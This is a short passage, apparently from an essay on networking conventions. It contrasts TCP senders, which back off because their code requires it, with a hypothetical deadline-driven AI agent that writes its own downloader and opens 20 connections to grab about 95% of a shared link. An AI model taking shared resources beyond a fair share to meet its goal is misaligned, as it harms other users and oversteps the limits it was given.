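In both cases, the software does not decide whether to follow the convention. A TCP sender backs off because its code requires it to, whereas an AI agent with a deadline might write its own download program and open 20 connections without modifying TCP. If every connection got an equal share, that agent would take 95% of a link it shared with one ordinary connection.
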